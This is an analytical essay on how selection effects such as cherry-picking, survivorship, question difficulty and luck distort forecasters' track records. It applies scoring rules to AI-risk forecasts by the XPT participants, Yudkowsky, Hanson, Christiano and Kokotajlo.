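# Selection effects in forecasters' track records and the weighing of views on AI risk

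## What a forecasting track record is and why it enters the AI risk debate

A forecasting track record is the set of a person's past predictions with known outcomes, together with the scores those predictions earned. It lets outsiders judge someone whose reasoning they cannot check. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recounts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock came to the subject in the 1980s, when he noticed that eminent geopolitical analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. Such deep disagreement made it unclear what the word "expert" meant. Tetlock and others went on to run tournaments in which many people put probabilities on the same questions, and organisers scored the answers once the outcomes were known. People now cite those tournament records in the debate over whether advanced AI might kill everyone.

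The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022, best shows why track records enter the AI risk debate. Its 169 participants were either domain experts, with publications or work experience in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats, or "superforecasters", with outstanding scores from earlier tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median (middle) answers for all causes together, and Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a July 2023 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives the median answers for AI that most people quote.

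| Outcome by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median domain expert |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

"Catastrophe" meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and "extinction" a population below 5,000. The experts put the risk of extinction from AI at about eight times the superforecasters' figure. In percentage points, the groups differed most on AI and least on nuclear war. Different guesses about how far AI will get this century explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it. When the organisers later told superforecasters to assume that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can cheaply replace human labour) would arrive by 2070, their median estimate rose only to 1%.

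Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion, even with money on offer for persuading others. The Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people chosen for their disagreement. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group gave a 20% probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptical group gave 0.12%.

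Because the arguments have not settled the dispute, people appeal to credentials. Defenders of the low figure point out that superforecasters have been right before. Defenders of the high figure answer that the experts know the subject, and that a good record on elections and border clashes may not carry over to it. The experts' credentials have also been questioned. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part in the XPT and worried about AI more than most of the others, wrote that he had met no "expert" with much background in machine learning, though he saw only a fraction of the participants. One XPT team defended a low estimate partly by citing the track record of AI experts and enthusiasts, who it said had a history of predicting too much too soon.

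Alexander, for example, had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, eleven times the experts' median. He lowered his estimate to 20–25% because the two groups who disagreed with him had every qualification he normally asks for. He didn't lower it further because he thought the sceptics' arguments, as McCluskey described them, were poor.

The habit has continued. Chivers (2026) put the standing of the warning's backers in the headline, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, opens with a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic who puts the chance that AI kills all humans above 10%, and is suspicious of reducing such a complicated question to one number. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own. He concluded that superforecasters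 had underestimated progress more than AI experts had, while the heads of AI companies had been a little too optimistic. This reverses the usual ranking of superforecasters and experts, at least on the pace of AI, although the two groups scored about the same on the XPT's own short-run questions. AI models have also caught up with superforecasters on a standard benchmark, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives this as a reason to take the models' risk estimates seriously. The models' median estimate for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 12.3%, compared with 5% from the institute's panel of human experts.

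### Weighing a view by its holder's record

Weighing a person's view by their track record means treating their accuracy on past questions as evidence of their reliability on a new one. Most people do this without numbers. Ezra Karger, an economist who worked on the XPT, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that decision-makers already rely on other people's forecasts, mostly without spelling them out.

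The simplest way to combine numerical forecasts is a weighted average. Someone who trusts the two XPT groups equally gets a risk of extinction from AI of about 1.7%. Someone who gives the superforecasters three times the experts' weight gets about 1.0%, and the reverse weighting gives about 2.3%. Two people who agree about AI itself can therefore differ by more than a factor of two because they disagree about whom to trust.

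Using a forecaster's track record to weigh their views on AI risk takes two inferences. The first is that a good score reflects real skill, which fails if the record is incomplete or too short. The second is that skill on the old questions carries over to the new one, which fails if the questions are too different. Alexander (2026) makes the second point about AI forecasters in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writing that they now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that nobody yet knows how their ability falls off on other kinds.

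The extinction forecasts themselves can't yet be scored, though that would be better than relying on track records. They run to 2100, and extinction would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive to score them. Survival would be only weak evidence about which group was right, because the superforecasters gave it a probability of 99.62% and the experts 97%, a ratio of 1.027. A judge who thought the two groups equally likely to be right, and then saw humanity survive to 2100, should favour the superforecasters by 50.7% to 49.3%. Alexander makes the same point in words, and doubts that participants would have bothered to distort such small probabilities for a prize.

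Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe a field in which feedback on accuracy is slow and proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Slow feedback may affect the forecasts themselves as well as their scoring. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people look harder for confirming evidence as the risk of an embarrassing result recedes, and they found that the participants most worried about AI gave unusually extreme forecasts at long range but not at short range. A forecaster's track record therefore has to come from other questions that have already been resolved.

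### Scoring a probability

A probability forecast is a number between 0% and 100% attached to a question with definite terms and a date. *Compromising improves forecasting* quotes an early tournament question on whether Joseph Kabila would remain president of the Democratic Republic of the Congo through 31 January 2012. Once a question's outcome is settled, the question resolves (in this case, Yes) and forecasts on it can be scored.

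The commonest score is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over questions:

$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability given on question $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave Kabila a 90% chance of staying scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. If he had fallen, the same forecast would have scored (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25 whatever happens, so 0.25 is a useful baseline for a forecaster who adds no information.

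Some papers double the Brier score by adding up the squared gaps for both outcomes, Yes and No. The 90% forecast then scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it doesn't, and the constant 50% forecaster gets 0.5. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, by Good Judgment Project researchers, defines the score as a sum of this kind. Before comparing Brier scores from two papers, a reader should check which version each one uses, because 0.3 is poor on the single scale and respectable on the doubled one.

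The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. Higher is better, and a perfect forecast scores 0. A 90% forecast scores −0.105 if the event happens and −2.3 if it doesn't. The log score and the Brier score differ most at the extremes. Suppose one person gives an event 1%, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9. A forecast of 0% for something that then occurs scores minus infinity, and Metaculus caps binary forecasts at 0.1% and 99.9%, according to its *Scores FAQ*. The choice of score matters a good deal in arguments about small probabilities of terrible events, because being ten times too low barely affects the Brier score.

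Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters expect their best score when they state what they believe. The Metaculus page illustrates this with forecasts that a fair die will land on six. Under a simple rule that scores a forecast by the probability it gave to whatever happened, the honest forecast of 17% averages 0.72 and a forecast of 5% averages 0.80, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Under the log score, the honest forecast does better, averaging −0.45 against −0.54 for the exaggerated one.

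The same result holds for the Brier score. If the true chance is $p$ and the forecaster says $q$, the expected score is $p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2$, which equals $p(1-p)+(q-p)^2$. The first term comes from the uncertainty of the event, which the forecaster can't reduce. The second is the penalty for saying something other than $p$, and it is zero only when $q=p$. Informal tallies of who "called it" lack this property, because someone who said 51% gets the same credit as someone who said 99%.

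A forecaster's score reflects both skill, which would show up again on a fresh set of questions, and luck, which would not. The effect of luck can be large. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives a 90% chance to each of ten unrelated events. About a third of the time, all ten happen and the Brier score is an excellent 0.01. But about one time in fourteen, three or more fail to happen, and with three failures the score is 0.25, the same as for someone who said 50% throughout, even though the forecaster is just as skilled as before. The best protection is to pick out the good performers on one batch of questions and then look at how they do on the next. Scores that were partly lucky tend to move back towards the average, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

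### Superforecasters, the Good Judgment Project and Metaculus

Superforecasters were identified in such a test. Between 2011 and 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research arm of the US intelligence community, paid five university groups to compete at forecasting hundreds of events, such as naval clashes in the South China Sea or movements in the gap between Spanish and German bond yields. One of them, the Good Judgment Project, recruited volunteers from around the world. The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* describes how its researchers put the top 2% of the first year's forecasters into elite teams, which beat every other group. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, report that the superforecasters stayed accurate for two years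 running, though they were expected to slip back. This is good evidence of skill, but it is harder to say how much of that skill was individual, since they also worked together after the first year.

Most superforecasters qualified through the IARPA tournament, but Good Judgment Inc., the successor company, also adds top performers from its public site, Good Judgment Open, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Both groups earned the title of superforecaster mainly by forecasting geopolitical questions that resolved fairly soon.

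Metaculus is a public forecasting site where anyone can give probabilities on a wide range of questions. It scores these forecasts with variants of the log score, including a "peer score" that compares each person with the others on the same question, and publishes a combined community forecast. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* cites a case in which Metaculus users appear to have outdone specialists in infectious disease modelling on several questions about the pandemic.

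### Five places where selection distorts a record

A selection effect is a distortion caused by looking at an unrepresentative sample of cases. Selection effects can enter a track record at five points. It is best for an auditor to check these points in the order below, because a gap at an early point makes every later check unreliable, and statistical adjustment cannot recover a prediction that nobody wrote down.

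1. Statements come first, meaning which of a person's predictions reach the record at all. Admirers collect the hits and critics the misses, and a vague remark can harden into a forecast once the outcome is in. Tetlock (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, contrasts tournaments, which require clear claims, with ordinary life, which offers "lots of rhetorical cover for concealing forecasting failures".

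2. People drop out of view. Survivorship leaves the forecasters who did well on display while the rest go quiet, and some participants abandon a tournament halfway, taking the rest of their record with them.

3. Questions differ in difficulty. On events that happen 2% of the time, anybody who says 2% throughout gets a Brier score of about 0.02 with no insight whatever. On true coin-flips the best possible expected score is 0.25. A person who answered mostly the first sort will look brilliant beside a person who answered the second.

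4. Only outcomes so far count, and they do not arrive evenly. A question on whether something will happen before 2030 can resolve Yes next week but can resolve No only at the deadline. In AI, a forecast of slow progress can fail within months, while a forecast of disaster by 2100 cannot fail until 2100.

5. Length decides how much room luck has. Short records scatter widely, so the top and the bottom of any ranking fill up with people who answered few questions. If a thousand people call ten coin tosses each, about one of them will get all ten right, and that is the one who gets quoted.

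## Collecting one person's predictions without picking the hits

Most people cited on AI risk have no tournament record. Their predictions appear in essays, interviews, occasional bets and, in a few cases, published scenarios of the future. Someone has to turn this material into a track record before it can be scored, and that person usually knows the outcomes and already has an opinion of the forecaster.

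### From statements to scorable forecasts

Predictions taken from essays tend to lack the definite terms, date or probability needed to score them, so an auditor has to make judgement calls. In the steps below, the auditor makes most of those calls before being able to see whom they help.

1. Fix the sources and the period before reading. "Everything on the personal blog from 2015 to 2022, plus these three interviews" is a rule that other people can check. "The important posts" is not, because people remember posts that turned out very well or very badly.
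2. Copy out every statement about the future that could turn out false, asides included, with its date and the sentences around it.
3. Write down how to treat vague statements, partial hits and missing probabilities, and only then look up outcomes.
4. Keep every version of a forecast and score it as of its own date. A revision adds a row to the list and never replaces one.
5. Give the list to someone with the opposite opinion of the forecaster and ask what is missing.

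Nobody can follow step 3 perfectly for a famous person, because everyone knows how chatbots turned out. Trying the rules on a different forecaster first helps a little.

Step 5 works better if the admirer and the critic each compile a list alone, because the overlap lets you estimate roughly how many predictions both have missed. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way. If the admirer finds 20 predictions, the critic finds 15, and 5 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 5 = 60. The two have found 30 of these, so about 30 are missing. The estimate will be too high if they look for different things, as admirers and critics do, but a small overlap still suggests that neither list is close to complete.

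The rule for counting partial hits can change a score a lot. The annual State of AI Report (2026) includes a public scorecard of its own year-ahead predictions, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 graded so far. The hit rate is 48% if partial hits earn nothing, 57% if they earn half a point, and 67% if they count in full. It also helps to write down in advance what would change a verdict. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) does this for a well-known 2024 essay that predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027. It grades three of the main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade, and lists the evidence that would change each grade.

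### Yudkowsky and a list made only of misses

The best-known attempt to audit one person's record on AI risk broke several of these rules. Garfinkel (2022), *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, argued that newcomers give too much weight to the views of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did more than almost anyone to develop the case that AI could kill everyone and now thinks it almost certainly will. Garfinkel listed six examples of views he considered dramatic and overconfident, and acknowledged that they were cherry-picked. He also gave roughly even odds that he would later want to correct something in the post, partly because Yudkowsky hadn't had time to check it.

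Only three of the six examples are forecasts of events. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology by 2010 and human extinction from it by default. In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020. In a 2008 debate he expected a small group with little computing power to set off a sudden explosion in machine intelligence. The other three are criticisms that he treated the early arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive, relied too heavily on theorems about consistent preferences, and never acknowledged his mixed record. These may be fair, but no outcome could settle them, so they don't belong in a track record. Garfinkel later wrote that he might drop the one about theorems.

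How badly the 2001 forecast missed depends on how one reads the surrounding sentences. Yudkowsky wrote that his AI would arrive "probably around 2008 or 2010", then added that this was only a guess and depended heavily on funding. He never gave a probability, so a defender might read the 2005–2020 range as a 70% forecast, with a Brier score of 0.49, while a critic might read it as 90%, with a score of 0.81. The 1999 forecast also exists in more than one version, because Yudkowsky has since quoted a line he wrote that year predicting nanotechnological war before 2015. Both versions failed, and both should go on the list.

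Garfinkel's critics objected mainly to the dates. Yudkowsky was about 20 in 1999, and his website asks readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. Some critics compared citing his early forecasts to digging up a high-school essay. Garfinkel answered that few students start an organisation and devote years to it because of an essay, and that an early forecast of near-term extinction from a new technology is unusually relevant to a later one. A disowned forecast still belongs in the record, though visibly learning from it is a reason to expect fewer such mistakes. A cutoff date is legitimate if the auditor sets it beforehand and applies it to hits as well as misses, and to everyone else in the comparison. The choice of date matters here because a 2002 cutoff would remove both of the misses that Garfinkel thought fairly clear-cut.

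The larger problem is how Garfinkel found his examples. He had been reading old papers and mailing lists, came away with a poor impression of Yudkowsky's record, and wrote down the cases that came to mind first. He had wanted to present them as the main beliefs behind each stage of Yudkowsky's career, but realised he couldn't defend that and had no time for a full accounting. Six misses might come from a dozen predictions or from a hundred and twenty. He defended cherry-picking as fair when someone is already widely admired and often advertises their own successes. I think he is half right, because a few misses are enough to refute a claim of near-perfect foresight but can't give an error rate.

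Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, replied that most people escape such lists only because they have never made a big claim, and that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for original thinkers. He added that some people state their own raw view while others state an average of everyone's views, which makes the second group look more sober. Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety, agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident and still thought Yudkowsky's stated beliefs were useful evidence about how far to trust him. Ngo's objection is a good argument against comparing Yudkowsky with people who make fewer claims. The remedy is to report the number of dated claims beside the number of misses, so that someone who has made no dated claims is shown as having no record rather than a clean one.

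### Robin Hanson under the same rules

In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky argued against the economist Robin Hanson, a prominent sceptic about sudden AI takeover. Yudkowsky pictured "a brain in a box in a basement", where a few programmers find a deep insight and their program then rewrites itself. Hanson thought computing power and "content", meaning data, would matter more. Progress since then has needed enormous amounts of both, and Garfinkel judged that Hanson's side had held up better.

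An auditor who stopped there would be picking Hanson's hits, as Yudkowsky's admirers pick his. Hanson also praised Cyc, a long-running project to type common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, which now looks like a dead end. He wasn't imagining anything like today's neural networks, and his claim about computing power had no date or quantity attached. Anyone who generously reads that claim as foresight about the modern approach should be as generous to Yudkowsky's idea that AI would start to speed up its own development. By November 2026 that idea had some support. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used outside evaluators' figures to estimate that AI was making progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Yudkowsky's basement prediction still looks wrong, and it is too early to judge his prediction of a sudden takeover.

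Numbers copied from the debate without their context can also mislead. Garfinkel's main text says Yudkowsky suggested that economic output could plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. According to Garfinkel's footnote, Hanson raised that figure, and Yudkowsky replied that it "doesn't sound right" except for the tail end, after the AI had nanotechnology. Yudkowsky's own guess, still an extreme one, was some years of build-up, then growth of two to six orders of magnitude before nanotechnology and more after it.

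Two statements from one debate are also too few to judge Hanson's track record. The book of the debate is 741 pages long, and Garfinkel was working from old notes. A fair audit would go through the whole book for both Hanson's and Yudkowsky's predictions.

### The Olympiad forecasts

Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected smoother progress, made their disagreement much easier to check. In late 2021 they discussed whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) recorded his own forecast of 8% and Yudkowsky's of 16% before the outcome was known. AI systems reached gold standard in July 2025.

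Yudkowsky's Brier score on the question is 0.71 and Christiano's is 0.85, and people tend to remember this as a win for Yudkowsky. But both thought gold unlikely, and both did far worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored. Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction site, were closer in early 2022, when one of them bet the price down from 58% to 40%.

Christiano calculated in advance how much credit each forecaster could gain, measured in bits. A forecaster gains one bit over another by giving twice the probability to what happened. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84), about an eighth of a bit. Stating this beforehand kept either man from exaggerating the result afterwards. Christiano first suggested that one bit should double Yudkowsky's weight relative to his own, but then agreed with a commenter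 that this was too strong for a question each had thought about for a few hours.

Scoring the wrong version of a forecast would have changed the result. Early in the conversation, before he looked at past problems and medal thresholds, Christiano had said "<4%". Using that number would have given Yudkowsky two bits instead of one. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%", which is not a single probability, so Christiano emailed him to say he would treat it as exactly 16%.

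They also had to agree on what they were forecasting. The original challenge required the AI to be open-source before the contest. Yudkowsky thought this requirement was silly and forecast only that the capability would exist by the end of 2025. In his notes on the Manifold question *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano discusses the difference between "end of 2025" and "before the 2025 IMO". He eventually confirmed that the question had resolved Yes. Because this went against his own forecast, his confirmation is about as good a check as an auditor can get.

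Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the single hardest problem in one of those years, a forecast few people bring up. He defined "hardest" in advance as usually problem 6, but problem 3 if that was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. In 2024 a Google DeepMind system solved problem 6, but that year problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so problem 3 counted as the hardest, and the system failed to solve it. The systems that reached gold in 2025 missed problem 6. On those results, the event did not happen, and Christiano's Brier score is 0.0016. A list that includes only the famous question omits this forecast. Yudkowsky gave no number for it, so we can't use it to compare how well the two forecast.

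### Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario

Scenarios are harder to score than bets because they contain dozens of statements and no probabilities. In *What 2026 looks like*, published more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) described AI's development year by year from 2022. Four years later, Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that "He got it all right", then listed exceptions. Alexander was not a neutral judge, because he had just written a new scenario with Kokotajlo. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the essay with Kokotajlo, found it "frighteningly accurate" and pressed him on the misses.

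How accurate the scenario looks depends on how one reads its dated statements. Kokotajlo's statement that in 2024 the United States and China were in a "full-on chip battle" could be a forecast that the battle would be under way that year or that it would begin then. The table applies both readings to eight statements, chosen to show the difference rather than to sample the essay fairly.

| Statement | Scenario year | True in that year? | First came true about then? |
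|---|---|---|---|
| US–China chip battle with export controls | 2024 | Yes | No, late 2022 |
| AI plays the board game Diplomacy at expert level | 2025 | Yes, with caveats | No, late 2022 |
| Running models for longer matters more than making them bigger | 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| AI assistants do serious economic work | 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody trains a substantially bigger model | 2024 | No | No |
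| The chip shortage eases | 2024 | No | No |
| Kamala Harris wins the US presidency | 2024 | No | No |
| The internet splits into rival censorship zones | 2026 | No | No |

Four of the eight pass on the looser reading and two on the stricter one. The Harris statement comes from a passing phrase about "the lead-up to Harris' election". Nobody would recall it as a prediction, which is why step 2 includes asides. Kokotajlo also wrote in his entry for 2023 that self-driving cars "don't seem to be happening anytime soon". He cited this to Collier as evidence that he had not been too bullish about the physical world, yet driverless taxis were already carrying paying passengers in Phoenix in 2023. Because "anytime soon" gives no date, the auditor has to score the prediction using the rule for vague statements.

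Kokotajlo readily conceded most of the misses. He had expected AI propaganda to reshape politics, and told Collier that he was probably wrong, though he thought the true effect was hard to measure. He had expected new chip factories too soon, but said his claims about them weren't quantitative enough to judge how far off he was. He had also kept the original 2021 text and added later corrections as marked edits, the practice recommended in step 4.

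In 2021 Kokotajlo challenged critics to produce a scenario of their own from that year that was equally detailed and more accurate. The challenge has some force, because a detailed story offers far more chances to be wrong than an essay about broad trends. Kokotajlo said he fully expected reality to diverge from his story quickly. But he wrote it for a workshop where other people were also writing scenarios, and only his became famous. The natural test is to grade all of them together, so that the famous one isn't the only one counted.

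### Grading *AI 2027* and its changing dates

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) put more numbers into their next scenario, *AI 2027*, in which AI automates its own research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Ten months later they graded their predictions in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, so the gain was about a fifth of what they predicted. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion.

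The 65% figure depends on how the team averaged the results. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule. A simple average of all 15 is 75%, and the median is 84%. The team averaged by category instead, because they thought computing power was less informative about AI's abilities. That choice made their own forecast look worse, which counts in their favour.

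Predictions of METR's "time horizons", the length of coding task that an AI can complete reliably, are harder to score. Progress was 0.66 times as fast as on the team's published graph, but 1.04 times as fast as on a central trajectory from their model. The team said the published graph contained an error. An auditor should score the graph, since it is what readers saw in April 2025, and report the 1.04 figure beside that score.

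The team found the story's unquantified claims mostly on pace, but these verdicts deserve more caution because the forecasters graded themselves. Some of the claims were already true at publication, and an auditor should drop those. The forecasters acknowledged this about one claim, on how companies train models to follow written rules. One reader asked how the team could grade a prediction about the leading company's head start without naming the leader.

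The dates of Kokotajlo's AGI forecasts have moved both ways. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives his median, the date by which he thought AGI as likely as not, at each point:

| When he said it | Median date for AGI |
|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 (inferred from 30% by 2040) |
| November 2020 | 2030 |
| August 2021 | 2029 |
| December 2022 | 2027 |
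| April 2025 | 2028 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 |

The team published the list because newspapers had reported that Kokotajlo was pushing back a 2027 forecast. In April 2025 he considered 2027 the most likely single year, but his median was 2028. The median was later because the possible dates extend much further after the most likely year than before it. Several newspapers had compared his old most likely year with a new median, which exaggerated the change. The mistake was easy to make, since the scenario's title was a year and the authors did not add a prominent note about medians until November 2025.

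The dates moved earlier again in 2026. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved their dates slightly earlier. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues wrote that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down, and gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

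Those two words suggest that the April 2025 scenario was the real forecast and everything since was a detour, but the team's own post gives a reason to count the later forecasts too. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive they had, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. If the estimate of 1.7 is right, that forecast was far too cautious, with a log score below −3.2, and it belongs in the record as much as the bug-fixing test, where they expected too much. This conclusion is provisional because the evaluators' range for the overall speed-up was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

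Christiano has also changed his forecast. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano said in November that AI might be in a position to take over within 6 to 12 months. An auditor can't score that forecast yet but can record it now, with its date, next to the 8% he gave the Olympiad. Kokotajlo's list includes both his December 2022 median, which will look excellent if AGI arrives in 2027, and his January 2026 median, which would then be about three years late.

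## Finding the forecasters who are missing

People audited the predictions of Yudkowsky, Hanson, Christiano and Kokotajlo because these forecasters were already well known. A complete list of one person's predictions still leaves out everyone who made similar predictions and stayed obscure. How impressive a good record is depends partly on how many of those people there were.

### Luck in a large crowd

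If a thousand people each call ten coin tosses, about eleven will get nine or more right. Only those eleven get interviewed, though they would average five right on another ten tosses, like everyone else.

Real forecasters differ in skill, so a perfect record is some evidence of it. Suppose ten of the thousand can call 80% of tosses correctly and the other 990 are guessing. Over ten tosses, the skilled forecasters produce 1.07 perfect records on average and the guessers produce 0.97, so someone with a perfect record is about as likely to be lucky as skilled. If only one person in the thousand has that skill, the chance that someone with a perfect record is skilled falls to about 10%.

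An auditor who knows the size of the crowd can estimate how many good records to expect from luck alone. In a crowd of a thousand, luck could account for eleven people with nine or more correct calls. Finding 33 would suggest that about two thirds of them had something besides luck. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) argues that tournament winners are often lucky for the same reason.

A rougher version of the same count is possible for people quoted on AI. A very accurate scenario written for Kokotajlo's 2021 workshop is more impressive if five people wrote one than if two hundred did, because among two hundred somebody was likely to come close.

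### When the losers leave

Dropout can make track records look better than they should, even when nobody selects the best forecasters. Suppose a group of forecasters are equally skilled, and their scores differ only by luck and follow a bell curve. If the worse half leaves, the remaining forecasters' scores average √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations better than the true mean. The table shows the effect when different shares of the group leave, starting with the worst scorers. The last column assumes a true average Brier score of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.03.

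| Share that leaves | Remaining average, in standard deviations above the true mean | Average Brier score on display |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.200 |
| Worst 10% | 0.20 | 0.194 |
| Worst 25% | 0.42 | 0.187 |
| Worst 50% | 0.80 | 0.176 |
| Worst 90% | 1.75 | 0.147 |

A longer record doesn't remove this bias. If a thousand equally skilled forecasters start and the worse half leaves after each of four rounds, about 62 remain, and in every round those 62 averaged 0.8 standard deviations above their true skill. Luck normally evens out over several rounds, but here the people with bad luck left each time. In a fifth round, the 62 would score like anyone else.

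### Mutual funds

Finance researchers have studied survivorship closely because poorly performing mutual funds close and often vanish from the databases. Morningstar's OnDisc, for example, reported returns back to 1976 but only for funds that still existed. *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies* (Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues, 1992) showed that such data can make past returns appear to predict future ones when they don't. In its numerical examples, the effect was large enough to explain the evidence that other researchers had found for lasting skill.

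The effect depends on some funds being more volatile than others, and it is easiest to see with forecasters who have no skill. A hundred cautious forecasters score 0 every year. A hundred bold ones score +2 or −2 each year depending on a coin toss, and anyone who scores −2 quits. After two years, 25 bold forecasters remain alongside the 100 cautious ones. Every remaining forecaster who did well in the first year also did well in the second, so first-year success seems to predict second-year success perfectly, even though the bold forecasters' scores were random.

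Hendricks, Patel and Zeckhauser (1997), in *The J-Shape of Performance Persistence Given Survivorship Bias*, reran the 1992 simulation and found a way to detect survivorship bias. They simulated 600 equally skilled funds and removed the worst 10% each year, which left 393 after four years. When they split the survivors into two groups by past performance, the better group also did better later, even though its funds had no more skill. When they used eight groups, later performance followed a J shape, with the worst group doing better than those just above it. Extreme results in either direction tend to come from volatile funds, and a volatile fund that survives has usually been lucky in its other years. Real funds showed no J, and their later performance rose fairly steadily from the worst group to the best, which suggests that some of their persistence was genuine. The paper mentions forecasting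 services as another business where survival depends on results, so an auditor with enough forecasters could look for the same J.

In *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues later assembled records for all known US diversified equity funds from 1962 to 1995, including defunct ones. Of the 2,071 funds, 725 had disappeared, and these had done about 4 percentage points a year worse than the survivors. Leaving them out raised the average annual return by 0.07 points in one-year samples and by about 1 point in samples longer than 15 years.

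Carhart and colleagues also found that looking only at surviving funds made past success seem less predictive, the opposite of the 1992 simulation. The results differ because a fund in the simulation closes after one bad year, while real funds seem to close after several. A real fund that had a terrible first year and is still open probably recovered in the second, so the survivors look more erratic than funds in general. The average record of surviving forecasters is too flattering in either case, but whether they also look too consistent depends on whether forecasters disappear after one disaster or several.

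### Being remembered for one extreme call

Forecasters can also go missing because nobody remembers them. Journalists and readers tend to remember people who predicted something almost nobody else expected. Denrell and Fang (2010) argued in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. They supported this with a formal model, two laboratory experiments and the Wall Street Journal's survey of economic forecasters.

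In the survey data, the analyst with the most correct extreme calls (six) had the worst overall accuracy. Denrell (2013), in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, says that this analyst's forecasts missed by 41.5%, compared with an average of 17.4% for the others. He also describes Sung Won Sohn, who correctly predicted high inflation when the consensus forecast was low. Sohn credited a visit to a California clothing maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two previous periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

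NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that forecasters who overreact to signals are more likely to make extreme calls, so they make up a large share of the people whose extreme calls come true. Suppose that 10 of 100 economists are reckless and predict a crash half the time, whatever the evidence. The other 90 are careful and predict a crash 10% of the time when one is coming and 1% of the time when none is. When a crash comes, 5 reckless economists and 9 careful ones will have predicted it, so 36% of those who were right are reckless. After two crashes, about 2.5 reckless economists and 0.9 careful ones will have predicted both, so 74% of those who were right both times are reckless. The careful economists' warnings are still far more informative, because they are ten times as likely to predict a crash when one is coming.

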